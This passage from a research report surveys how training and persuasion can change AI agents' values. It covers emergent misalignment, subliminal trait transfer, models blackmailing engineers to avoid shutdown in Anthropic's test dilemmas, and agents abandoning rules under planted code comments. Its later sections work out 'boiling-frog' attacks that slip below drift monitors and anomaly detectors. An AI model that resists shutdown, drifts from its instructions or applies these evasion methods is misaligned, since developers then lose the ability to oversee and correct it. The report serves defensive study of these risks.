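In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found much the same in four open models. Amplifying single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found stories about villains and domination.

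A second explanation is compatible with this one. *Follow the Gradient* describes research which found that being bad in general is a more stable solution, with a lower loss, than being bad only at the task. To learn the narrow version, a model has to learn the bad behaviour and also learn to limit it to the task. Similarly, with Clarke and colleagues' number lists, training favoured the smallest change that fitted the data.

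Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that a narrow lesson has a more local effect than replacing an agent's values with a villain's, as the persona account alone would suggest. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar 822 test prompts were to the training data, then scored the trained model's answers for evil. Answers tended to be less evil the more a prompt differed from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Each point was an average over as many as 20 prompts, so the answer to any one prompt is harder to predict. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that the misalignment was uneven across questions and that the model's activity before training helped to predict where it would appear.

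Form mattered as well as subject. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Scores for the same question also varied by 50 to 75 points out of 100 depending on which few random tokens were added to the end. Behavior that depends this much on random tokens is hard to call a value.

They also compared the trained models with ordinary models instructed to be evil, whose answers showed no consistent link with distance from the training data. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona. The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because the near-zero average correlation for the instructed models combines a strong negative correlation in one model with a strong positive one in another. Li and colleagues provide better evidence. They took a model trained on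 bad medical advice and removed the internal pattern associated with its own misalignment, which cut its rate of misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the pattern found in a copy trained on insecure code instead raised the rate to 15.3%. If both lessons had strengthened the same evil persona, removing the second pattern should also have lowered the rate.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile than their authors suggest. Training could strengthen a character and also teach the model to play it most readily in situations that resemble the lesson. This report defines values as dispositions that govern choices between goals, so such a model's values have changed, but only in some situations. That might be enough for an attacker. Someone who wants a purchasing agent to favour a supplier only needs the change to affect purchasing decisions. Wider changes, such as recommending bank robbery,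 would work against the attacker because somebody would notice them.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to it, unlike in emergent misalignment, where the training data contains something bad. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer containing anything other than numbers and separators. A second model, the student, trains on the remaining answers without seeing the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then tends to say cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in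 a small Qwen model. They also passed on broader misalignment this way.

The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting model. Cloud and colleagues proved a general result about this, and a simplified version shows why the shared start matters. Let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + εΔ, where θ₀ is the common starting point and εΔ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, even a list of numbers, this change shifts the outputs by about εJΔ, where J records how sensitive the outputs are to each weight. If the student also starts at θ₀ and takes one small step towards matching those outputs, its weights move by ηεJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

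Δ · (ηεJᵀJΔ) = ηε‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's trait, or at worst not at all, whatever the inputs are about. A student that starts from other weights has a different J, and the argument no longer applies.

The calculation doesn't give the size of the movement, and in practice the effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained students to prefer wolves, which the Qwen model named 8.9% of the time before training. Among students trained and tested with Qwen's default standing instructions, the highest rate was 50.4%, and that student's rate fell to 12.9% when the instructions were removed. Another student, trained with instructions that called it ChatGPT, named wolves 97.9% of the time under those instructions but 0.9% under Qwen's. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small set of extra weights,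 known as LoRA.

Composer's live training adjusts all its weights, so this evidence suggests it should be fairly safe. A private copy with its own small set of extra weights is closer to the conditions in which Nief and colleagues saw the effect. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains GPT-4o. An outsider would also need a teacher model built from nearly the same weights as the target. The agent itself meets that condition, so if it has acquired a bad trait and its developer trains the next version on its harmless-looking work, that version might pick up the trait even after someone has removed every suspicious record. Nobody has shown this in a live agent.

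Checking the content of training data is therefore an incomplete defence. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) showed more directly that training data can pass safety screening and still misalign a small research model.

### When developers try to shape values

Developers deliberately change models' values and have far more control than an attacker does, so their results are a useful guide to what an attacker could expect. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

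To reduce this misbehaviour, the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which it had behaved well. This lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. When they prompted the model to reason about its ethics in the training answers, then removed the prompt before training, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data. But training on dilemmas so similar to the test did not improve the model's behaviour in a broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test.

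Another dataset contained conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice, so Claude itself has no temptation to resist. Three million tokens of these conversations matched the result of 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, and the model also did better in the broader audit. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why) and stories about AIs behaving admirably cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a further experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Good values can therefore spread widely from a fairly narrow lesson, as bad ones can.

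Training does not dependably change an agent's values. Even Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what it believes itself, so it had learned some of its constitution as facts about a character it had not fully adopted. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' successes are compatible with this, since they came after trying many versions of the data, including some that looked sensible but barely worked.

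If Anthropic cannot count on its lessons spreading, an attacker probably can't either. In the least successful version of the training, the model wrote the answers and the researchers only selected the good ones. That version is the closest to what a user with a rating button can do. The advice dataset worked because, in a final step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. A user who can only approve or reject answers cannot rewrite them this way, though a system that turns users' corrections into training targets would offer something closer.

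Attackers also have some advantages over defenders. Anthropic needs good behaviour in every situation, including ones it hasn't thought of, whereas an attacker may need bad behaviour in only a few, and can keep trying until a new version of the agent shows it. An attacker who only wants to do damage may not care what form it takes, and broad misalignment seems easier to produce than a precise set of values. But its form is hard to control. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code talked more about control and violating privacy, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to harm the user with more bad advice. Loyalty to a particular supplier was not among the side effects, and an attacker who wanted it would have to teach it directly.

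## Persuasion in conversation that is later trained into the weights

A supplier who wants a purchasing agent's loyalty could simply argue for it. Over a long exchange of messages, the supplier's representative might convince the agent that collecting competing quotes wastes its owner's money. But winning the argument doesn't change the agent's weights. Its answer y depends on the weights θ, the question x and whatever text c is in its context, so persuasion only replaces

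π_θ(y | x) with π_θ(y | x, c),

and the old answer returns once c is gone. For the change to last, later training has to find new weights θ′ for which

π_θ′(y | x) ≈ π_θ(y | x, c).

The agent would then act as it did when the argument was in its context, even though the argument is no longer there. Training that turns recent experience into lasting changes to the weights is called consolidation. An attacker needs both persuasion and consolidation, because consolidation can only preserve the effect of an argument that succeeded, and without it that effect ends with the conversation.

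### How far a conversation can move an agent

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a rule in their standing instructions, followed by 12 consecutive tasks. Comments planted in the code argued against the rule, in tones ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to a mandatory legal notice. Each rule favoured one value in a pair: useful data or privacy, convenience or security, efficiency or security. The researchers tested rules favouring each side of each pair, with and without the comments, running GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 ten times each.

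Under one rule, the agent had to save time by skipping a fresh login check. When comments urged security, GPT-5 mini went from never breaking this rule to breaking it in every run by the ninth task. Comments urging privacy had a similar effect when the rule was to export users' data without anonymising it, and Haiku 4.5 also broke that rule. But when the rule protected privacy or security, comments against it hardly changed either model's behaviour. Grok Code Fast 1, however, exported personal data after comments said that anonymising it reduced accuracy. An attacker is therefore more likely to succeed by appealing to something the agent already values, for example with an invented security concern.

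Violations mostly rose over the 12 tasks when the comments were present. The agent had also read more comments by the later tasks, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of longer work from that of more pressure. In one case, two models broke a rule more often over time without any pressure, but another model used to check for deliberate violations didn't find the same pattern, so these may have been mistakes. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier work in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, possibly because the instructions have less influence as other text accumulates.

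Newer models sometimes resist pressure to abandon their goals. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) found that every agent it tested drifted from its assigned goal under pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated that study's stock-trading simulation with newer models, which had to maximise profit while messages urged them to cut emissions. All but the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the goal for 30 steps. GPT-5 mini resisted in this simulation but gave way completely in one of the coding tests, so resistance in one kind of work doesn't guarantee resistance in another.

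The newer models were less resistant to a bad example. When they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps, several continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In another test, Menon and colleagues switched an agent's assigned goal from profit to emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, apparently because their own earlier actions had favored profit. So an attacker who gets an agent to act badly a few times may not need to keep persuading it.

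Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured both opinions and actions. They asked models about moral dilemmas and safety questions, put them through ten rounds of conversation with another model, and asked again. They measured behaviour by which action the model chose in a related task. The table gives the share of cases that changed when the persuader relied on factual information.

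| Model | Stated view, after debate | Stated view, after persuasion | Behaviour, after debate | Behaviour, after persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 40.6% | 43.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 40.0% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 23.9% | 25.0% |

In Geng and colleagues' study, Claude changed its stated views far less often than GPT-5 but changed its behaviour almost as often, so asking an agent for its opinion is a poor way to tell whether someone has influenced it. Stated views shifted in the early rounds, but behaviour kept shifting as the conversation grew longer. The study measured both straight after the conversation and did not test how long the changes would survive further talk on other subjects.

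Language models can be surprisingly easy to talk out of correct answers. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested this by arguing against correct answers to yes-or-no questions for up to four turns, checking the model's answer separately each time so that polite agreement didn't count. GPT-4o-mini held out in 71.7% of cases on average, but in only 42.9% of those about medicine. Llama 3.2-3B held out in only 3.5% of cases, usually giving in at the first attempt. Larger models weren't always more resistant, as the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 did worse than the 7-billion one.

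Other studies found less movement, or movement that didn't last. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), at most 6.4% of simulated people changed their values over repeated conversations. In *Model vs. User* (2026), attempts to steer models towards valuing power worked for three or four turns, but with one method the model had reverted by the seventh. The amount of movement can also depend on the subject. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of Qwen 3 32B over conversations of up to 15 turns. The activity moved well away from the model's usual assistant character in conversations about therapy or philosophy, but only slightly in coding and writing.

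None of these conversations changed a model's weights. Start a new conversation, and the persuaded agent is back where it began.

### How consolidation works

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) presents the most fully described method, which Google Research (2026) called "the sleep framework" in a post of 27 October. While awake, the model takes in new text and holds it in parts of the network that change quickly. During sleep, it takes in nothing from outside and goes through two phases, consolidation and "dreaming".

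In consolidation, the model as it stood before sleep acts as the teacher. The student is the same model with its fast memory about to be overwritten and a small set of new weights added to a slower part of the network. Only the new weights are trained, which protects older knowledge. The teacher generates text, and the student learns to maximise

(1 − α) · E[r(y)] − α · E[D(teacher ‖ student)].

D measures how far the student's word probabilities differ from the teacher's, r rewards the student for continuing the teacher's text with the same meaning and similar wording, and α balances the two. The formula doesn't measure whether the teacher is right. If an argument had changed the teacher's answers, the student would be rewarded for copying the change. The process repeats along a chain of memories, each slower than the last, so a lesson may have to persist through several transfers before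 it reaches the most stable one.

In dreaming, the model writes practice material for itself. Some randomly chosen parts of the network also contribute, to mix unrelated knowledge. A filter keeps the samples that look most useful, plus a few at random. The system then trains a separate copy of the model on each kept sample and rewards the model for writing that sample only if the copy does better at a given task.

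This is research, and Google has not said that any of its products use it. Search Engine Journal notes that the experiments in the post used open Qwen models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and that new facts came from documents, not conversations with users. *Language Models Need Sleep* by Lee, McLeish and colleagues, a different paper with the same title, presents a method that converts recent context into weights before clearing it, and tests it on controlled synthetic tasks.

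Training a model on its own past transcripts sounds simpler, but it doesn't automatically preserve what happened in them. If the transcript still contains the attacker's argument, the model already gives the persuaded answer in that situation. On average, imitating its own answers there has no effect, because

E[ ∇ log π_θ(y | x, c) ] = 0

when the current model wrote y. (The probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1, so raising some must lower others, and these changes cancel out.) The training has to favour some answers over others, or remove the argument from the input, before it can teach the model anything lasting.

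*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) removes it. The method looks at what the model would have said had it known the user's next message, u, and trains it to answer that way without seeing the message. In outline, the signal for each word w of the answer is

log [ π_θ(w | x, u) / π_θ(w | x) ],

leaving out the words that precede it. If the user's reply raises a word's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the signal is log 3, or about 1.1. An irrelevant reply leaves the probability alone and gives a signal of zero, which is why the method copes well with noisy conversations. Unfortunately, a persuasive reply is exactly the kind that moves the probabilities most. The paper acknowledges that the method cannot by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones.

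This method and OpenClaw-RL, from Wang and colleagues, are research systems too. Composer is in use, but the published accounts of its live training don't describe a method for preserving arguments. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay from June 2026, argues that AI companies are throwing away their most valuable data by not training on on-the-job experience. Anthropic's "dreaming" changes Claude's notes, not its weights. According to *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Qubit, Claude kept falling off the same ledge in a Pokémon game because it had noted a building on the wrong side of a mountain. Between sessions, it compared the note with the session's log and corrected it. This check works for Claude's own mistakes but would be less useful against a lie, since the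 log would accurately record what Claude was told.

### One claim on its way into the weights

Suppose the purchasing agent now accepts that competing quotes waste money and has stopped asking for them in this conversation. Its developer runs a system that combines the methods above.

The supplier's claim might never reach training, because only some of the day's material is selected. Search Engine Journal's columnist expects a filter like Google's to favour facts that many sources agree on, which would work against the supplier. This is only an inference, and a filter that favours samples producing large gradients could help the supplier instead, since unfamiliar claims tend to produce them. An attacker may also be able to tailor text to the filter. In the text-memory systems that Yang and colleagues tested, tailoring the planted text to one system raised the text's chance of being stored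 from 61% to 77%.

Removing a claim from the training data may not remove its effect. Geng and colleagues had models read long political texts with up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question blanked out, and the models' opinions still shifted, with no consistent reduction. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) found something similar in training. Models picked up a belief from text that only showed how someone holding it would react to events, even when the belief was hard to infer from the sentences, though the shift was then smaller. A filter might therefore remove every statement that quotes are wasteful but leave transcripts in which the agent briskly orders without them, and these could still teach the belief.

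Whether training reinforces the habit the supplier encouraged depends on how the developer scores the agent. If the score is based on the prices the agent pays, training will probably discourage skipping quotes. If it is based on how quickly the agent completes orders, skipping quotes will look like an improvement. Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) show in *CONSCIENTIA* that training on persuasion can also make agents more resistant to it. In their simulated New York, 150 agents tried to reach their destinations while 100 others tried to talk them into passing billboards. After each round, the researchers labelled the agents' behaviour as desirable or undesirable and trained on the results with KTO. Over ten rounds, the share of travellers who reached their destination rose from 46.0% to 57.3%. The gain in safety was limited. Even in the best round, 70.7% passed a billboard, although the agents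 refused over 90% of the bad suggestions when they heard them. Huang, Kwak and An also trained models on arguments that had fooled them, which raised Mistral 7B's resistance from 35.7% to 79.3% but left the Llama models below 14%.

These researchers knew which outcomes were bad, but a developer who doesn't know that the supplier is manipulating the agent has to rely on the score to detect it.

A claim that scores well still has to compete with other users' experience. Suppose the agent skips quotes with probability p₀ ordinarily and p₁ after hearing the argument, and that a share f of the training records on this question come from persuaded conversations. If nothing in the question tells the two kinds of record apart, the best fit to the data is

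p = (1 − f) · p₀ + f · p₁.

With p₀ at 5% and p₁ at 80%, a share of 1% raises the agent's rate of skipping quotes to only 5.75%, while a share of 50%, which is conceivable in a private copy, raises it to 42.5%. Whether small shifts like the first can add up over many updates is a separate question. However, if the supplier's name appears in the question, it can act as a trigger that is enough for the supplier's purposes and that other users' records hardly weaken.

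Rehearsal can strengthen the claim only if it happens to appear in the agent's dreams. If it appears in one dream out of a thousand, a session of 500 dreams has a 61% chance of missing it, and later training may gradually erase it before it appears. But if the claim appears and the resulting copy scores better, the agent will learn to write more dreams like that one, with no further effort from the supplier.

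Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence, in which an ordinary persuasive conversation is selected for training, mixed with other users' data, and then affects the agent's behaviour in a new conversation. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) comes closest in one respect, because it compares frozen models with copies whose weights update during a conversation. In one set of five-turn conversations leading up to harmful requests, updating the weights changed the attack's success rate by no more than 2.5 percentage points in any of four models. But the earlier turns were still part of the conversation when the final request came, so this result doesn't measure what would remain for the next user.

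*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) studies the training stage without an attacker. It repeatedly trained Qwen3 14B on its own chats with friendly simulated users, who praised it when it first refused harmful requests. The model still became more willing to comply, and its score on a test of harmful compliance reached 41%. Training an agent on its own chats can evidently change its values in a direction that nobody in those conversations argued for. This is bad for the developer, but it also means that a persuader can't count on the agent learning what they intended.

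## Slow manipulation in steps too small to raise an alarm

In the purchasing agent's case, conversations in which the supplier had persuaded the agent made up 1% of the training records and raised its rate of skipping competing quotes from 5% to 5.75%. A developer who tests each checkpoint on 400 orders would probably miss this, because chance alone typically shifts the measured rate by about 1.1 percentage points. But the supplier can keep up the pressure through later updates. The small rises could then add up, depending on how strongly other people's data push the agent back towards its old behaviour. The developer's chance of noticing depends on what they compare each checkpoint with.

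### Comparing each version with the last

Suppose a release test compares each checkpoint's behaviour with the previous checkpoint's and raises an alarm if the change exceeds a threshold. An attacker who shifts the behaviour by 0.8 of the threshold at every update, always in the same direction, never sets it off. After 50 updates, the behaviour has moved by 40 times the threshold. At Composer's pace of one update every five hours, that takes 250 hours, or a little over ten days.

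The developer could instead compare every checkpoint with a fixed reference, an early checkpoint that it has tested thoroughly and trusts. The distance is then 0.8 times the threshold after one update and 1.6 times after two, so the alarm goes off at the second update, about ten hours in. The moving reference fails because each checkpoint that passes becomes the new reference, which resets the measured distance to zero.

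Some training methods, such as KTO, compare the model with a reference model that is normally replaced at the start of each training round. Within a round, approving the same answer repeatedly has less and less effect as the model moves away from the reference. Once the reference is replaced, another thumbs-up has its full effect again.

A fixed reference has its own difficulty, which is that honest training also moves the agent. If k steps of size s point in independent random directions, they partly cancel, and the average squared distance from the start is

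E‖x₁ + … + x_k‖² = k · s²,

so the typical distance is s√k. Fifty random steps of 0.8 thresholds carry the agent about 5.7 thresholds away, compared with 40 for directed steps. That is still well over one threshold, and harmless wandering would typically set off the alarm at the second update too.

The developer can allow for this by letting the threshold grow with √k. An alarm set at three times the typical random distance would catch the directed attack at the tenth update, after about two days. An attacker can avoid detection for longer by pushing more gently, but each update then achieves very little. If they add a directed part d to random steps of size s, the directed total, kd, exceeds the typical random distance only when k exceeds (s/d)². With a push one-tenth the size of the random steps, this takes 100 updates, or about three weeks. With a push one-hundredth the size, it takes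 10,000 updates, or more than five years.

An agent that is getting better at its job should also move steadily away from its early checkpoint, so a strict comparison with that fixed reference will eventually raise an alarm even without an attack. The developer then has to review the agent and adopt a newer reference. If this happens every 50 updates, an attacker avoiding the alarm can move the agent by at most one threshold between reviews, so moving it 40 thresholds takes more than a year instead of ten days. This protection depends on careful review, because any manipulation the developer misses becomes part of the new reference.

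### Boiling-frog attacks on network monitors

Security researchers studied this kind of attack in network-monitoring software long before language-model agents existed. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested a detector that uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns behind most of the variation in a network's traffic. The detector treats these patterns as normal and raises an alarm when too much of the traffic doesn't fit them. Because traffic changes over time, the operator retrains the detector regularly.

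The attacker in this study plans to flood one route through the network with traffic, and first adds junk traffic, called chaff, along the same route. The detector learns that large swings on that route are normal, so it is more likely to miss the flood. On data from Abilene, an American research network, the detector missed 4% of floods after clean training. A week of chaff that raised traffic on the affected links by an average of 10% increased this to 24%. When the attacker instead increased the chaff slowly, by 5% a week for three weeks, a flood's chance of evading detection reached 50%.

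In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) called the slow version a "Boiling Frog" attack, after the folk tale that a frog will let itself be boiled if the water warms gradually. They explain that going slowly helps because, before each weekly retraining, the operator removes any traffic the current detector has flagged. A large amount of chaff is therefore likely to be removed, but a small amount gets through and makes the next detector a little more tolerant, so the attacker can add more the following week.

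In *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) compared chaff that grew by 1%, 2%, 5% and 15% a week. At 5% and 15%, the detector missed significantly more floods within a few weeks. The slower schedules took many weeks to have the same effect but were harder to notice. Chaff doubles in about five weeks at 15% weekly growth and in about 70 weeks at 1%.

These multi-week tests used simulated traffic whose general pattern stayed the same each week. Rubinstein and colleagues had six months of real Abilene data, but it changed so much that the detector didn't work consistently even without an attacker. They argue that steady traffic should be the easiest case for the detector, so its failure there is strong evidence against it. That is reasonable, but the tests can't show whether real changes in traffic would hide the chaff or cancel its effect. They also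 point out that a learner can't readily distinguish harmless drift from poisoning, which is the same problem a fixed reference has.

The proposed defence replaces variance, which a few extreme values can inflate, with a measure based on medians. In one example with heavy poisoning, the main pattern that ordinary PCA learned shifted sharply towards the attacked route, while the pattern that the robust version learned shifted only slightly.

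Slow poisoning does not work against every detector. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested neural-network detectors that kept learning from the sensors of a water-treatment system. Its algorithms could hide only four of ten attacks using poisoned readings that neither triggered an alert nor caused false alarms on valid data. Success depended heavily on where in the system the attack took place. A plausible reason is that the sensor readings are physically linked, so a detector that learns to accept a false water level may start rejecting true readings elsewhere.

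### How far a relearning detector can move

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010; journal version 2012), Kloft and Laskov worked out exactly how much an attacker can gain against a simpler detector. The detector represents each record as a point and averages the points to find a centre. It accepts any new point within a radius r of the centre, then updates the centre. The displacement D is how far the centre has moved towards the attacker's goal, measured in radii. The detector will accept a harmful record three radii from the original centre once D reaches 2.

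The attacker can add points but can't alter or delete existing ones. Their best move is always to place a point at the edge of the accepted region, one radius from the centre in the direction of the goal. How far this moves the centre depends on which past points the detector keeps.

If it remembers everything, starting with n ordinary points, the k-th attack point moves the centre by about 1/(n + k) of a radius. Adding up i such moves gives

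D ≤ 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

Each attack point moves the average less than the one before, because the average already includes more points. To reach a displacement D, the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points, a number that grows exponentially with D.

A detector that remembers everything also adapts more and more slowly to genuine change, which defeats the purpose of relearning. If it keeps only n points' worth of memory, every attack point moves the centre by 1/n of a radius, however many came before, so

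D = i/n.

This is exact when each new point replaces one point's worth of the current average. It holds on average when the detector discards a random point, and Kloft and Laskov reach the same pessimistic conclusion for discarding the oldest. They also simulated discarding the point nearest to the new one, which preserves variety. The centre still moved at a steady rate, and it moved faster when the data had more dimensions.

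Both results assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. Suppose instead that they supply a share v and ordinary users supply the rest. An attack point is one radius ahead of the centre, while an ordinary point is, on average, still at the original centre, D radii behind. The expected change in D with each new point is therefore

[v − (1 − v) · D] / n.

As D grows, the ordinary points pull back harder. The two forces balance when D = v/(1 − v), and the expected displacement cannot exceed this value however long the attack lasts. To reach a displacement of D, the attacker therefore needs a share of more than D/(1 + D). For n = 10,000, the three results compare as follows.

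| Displacement wanted | Attack points needed, unlimited memory | Attack points needed, fixed window | Share needed when others also supply data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | about 17,200 | 10,000 | more than 50% |
| 2 radii | about 63,900 | 20,000 | more than 66.7% |
| 4 radii | about 536,000 | 40,000 | more than 80% |

An attacker who supplies 5% of new data points can expect to move the centre by at most 0.053 radii, so they never reach a displacement of 2 radii. They get halfway to their limit after about 7,300 new points, of which they supply about 365. After that, a growing share of their points only offsets the pull of ordinary data.

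A limit of 0.053 radii leaves little margin, because some attackers don't need to go far. Kloft and Laskov tested their theory on real requests to a web server and 20 kinds of web server attack. The attacks lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the accepted region, so by their theory an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. They simulated one attack for which the theory gave a minimum share of 15.2%, and it failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%, a close match. Supplying 15% of the traffic would be expensive on a busy site but might be easy on a quiet one.

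### When ordinary data stop pulling back

The limit of v/(1 − v) depends on ordinary data staying centred where they began and on the detector still learning from all of them. Kloft and Laskov describe the second assumption as rather artificial. Once the centre has moved, some ordinary points fall outside the accepted region and the detector rejects them. These points no longer pull the centre back, and if enough of them are rejected, the attacker can make rapid progress.

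They propose watching the share of ordinary points that the detector wrongly rejects. If this exceeds a limit α, the operator restores a safe earlier version and stops the updates for a while. If the ordinary data are also symmetric around their centre, the expected displacement is then at most

[v + α(1 − v)] / [(1 − v)(1 − α)].

If the attacker's share is 5% and α is 0.5%, this comes to 0.058 radii, barely above the earlier 0.053. The safe version works as a fixed reference.

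Attackers can exploit this protection by deliberately pushing the rejection rate over the limit, which stops the detector from learning. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related attack on a defence that writes its own security rules after seeing successful attacks. The attacker lets the defence learn from a real attack, and the resulting rule blocks that attack but also keeps disrupting the agent's service.

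For a learning agent, the other assumption is more doubtful. Ordinary web traffic doesn't change because a detector's centre has moved, but much of an agent's training data comes from its own behaviour. When the purchasing agent serves customers who have never dealt with the supplier, its transcripts record whatever it now does. If those customers don't object and training treats the transcripts as examples to follow, the rate of skipping quotes after each update is

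p_k = 0.99 · p_(k−1) + 0.01 · 0.8,

which gives p_k = 0.8 − 0.75 · 0.99^k when it starts at 5%. No single update raises the rate by more than 0.75 percentage points, yet after 50 updates it has reached 34.6%. If the ordinary records had gone on showing the original 5%, it would have stayed at 5.75% throughout.

Even weak correction makes a large difference. Suppose customers' complaints and the price-based part of the score together bring the ordinary records a tenth of the way back to 5% at each update. The rate of skipping quotes then levels off at just under 12%. That is more than double the original 5%, but the supplier could push it no higher without a larger share of the data.

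The same change to Kloft and Laskov's model shows what happens to their limit. If the centre of the ordinary data follows the detector for a share h of its displacement, the limit becomes

v / [(1 − v)(1 − h)].

For an attacker with 5% of the data, this limit is 0.053 radii when h is 0 and 0.53 when h is 0.9. When h is 1, there is no limit. The attacker can then reach a displacement of 2 with 20,000 points, the same number they would need with full control, but those points are spread among 400,000 records.

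The size of h for a real agent is unknown. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, some agents kept favouring profit because their own earlier actions had done so, which suggests that h can be well above zero. However, those agents were influenced by text in their context, and their weights never changed. Training Qwen3 14B on its own chats also made it more compliant with harmful requests, without an attacker. But a programmer whose code stops working will complain regardless of what the agent did last week, so behaviour whose effects users notice should be harder to shift gradually than behaviour they can't check.

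Ordinary data also can't counteract manipulation on subjects missing from that data, such as a backdoor's trigger or an obscure product. An attacker with a tiny share of total traffic might supply nearly all the records on such a subject. The relevant v is then close to 1, and the limit is far too high to offer protection.

### Gradual change in reinforcement-learning agents

Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, studied how fast a change has to be before a monitor detects it. He trained agents to control four simulated robots, and for each robot he trained a second network to predict its next sensor readings. Errors in the readings should make these predictions worse. Each test began with 300 normal steps as a fixed baseline. Over the next 700 steps, he added a growing error to the robot's readings of its own speed.

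With every detector he tried, the detection rate rose from almost 0% to almost 100% over a narrow range of drift rates. This threshold varied a great deal. For one robot, the HalfCheetah, it ranged from 0.0003 to 0.004 per step depending on the detector's settings. A larger prediction network made more accurate predictions but barely changed the threshold, because the detectors judge each error against the network's normal variation, which also shrank.

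A fixed reference isn't enough by itself if the drift stays within the noise. But whether it stays there also depends on how long the test lasts. A drift of 0.0001 per step adds up to only 0.07 over 700 steps, and might well be noticeable after 7,000. Hong's detectors missed drift in a short episode, but this doesn't establish that a slow, steady drift can continue unnoticed forever.

He also found that no detector caught an error that rose and fell in a regular cycle, and concluded that this kind of monitor fundamentally cannot detect such drift. But the two kinds of error differed greatly in size, which makes the comparison less striking. At a setting of 0.01, the steady error reached 7 by the end of the test, while the cyclical one never exceeded 0.01. Even the strongest cyclical error peaked at 0.5. A cyclical change also keeps returning to its starting point, so it would be of limited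 use to someone who wants to change an agent's values permanently.

At a drift rate of 0.05, the one-legged robot Hopper fell over after an average of 25 steps, before any detector had raised an alarm. Hopper is an extreme case because it often fell even without meaningful drift, but a detector that needs to gather evidence can be too slow whenever a small change is enough to do serious harm.

The standard statistical way to detect slow drift is to add up small deviations over time, so that many in the same direction eventually set off an alarm. Hong tried one such method, CUSUM, but it raised an alarm more than 95% of the time when there was no drift. The prediction errors varied too much in normal operation for a method designed for steady noise. A learning agent's behaviour is unlikely to be any steadier, since its tasks and users change from day to day.

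Hong's drift affected what the agents sensed, while their weights stayed fixed. The other recent evidence concerns memory. *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can "Poison" Their Memories*, a September 2026 article in Homeland Security Newswire by one of the researchers involved, describes 2,614 simulated attacks on agents that store notes. Slow-drift attacks could escape checks of individual steps and became apparent only in later interactions. This is consistent with the arithmetic, but stored notes can mislead an agent without changing its weights.

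### What carries over to a language model's weights

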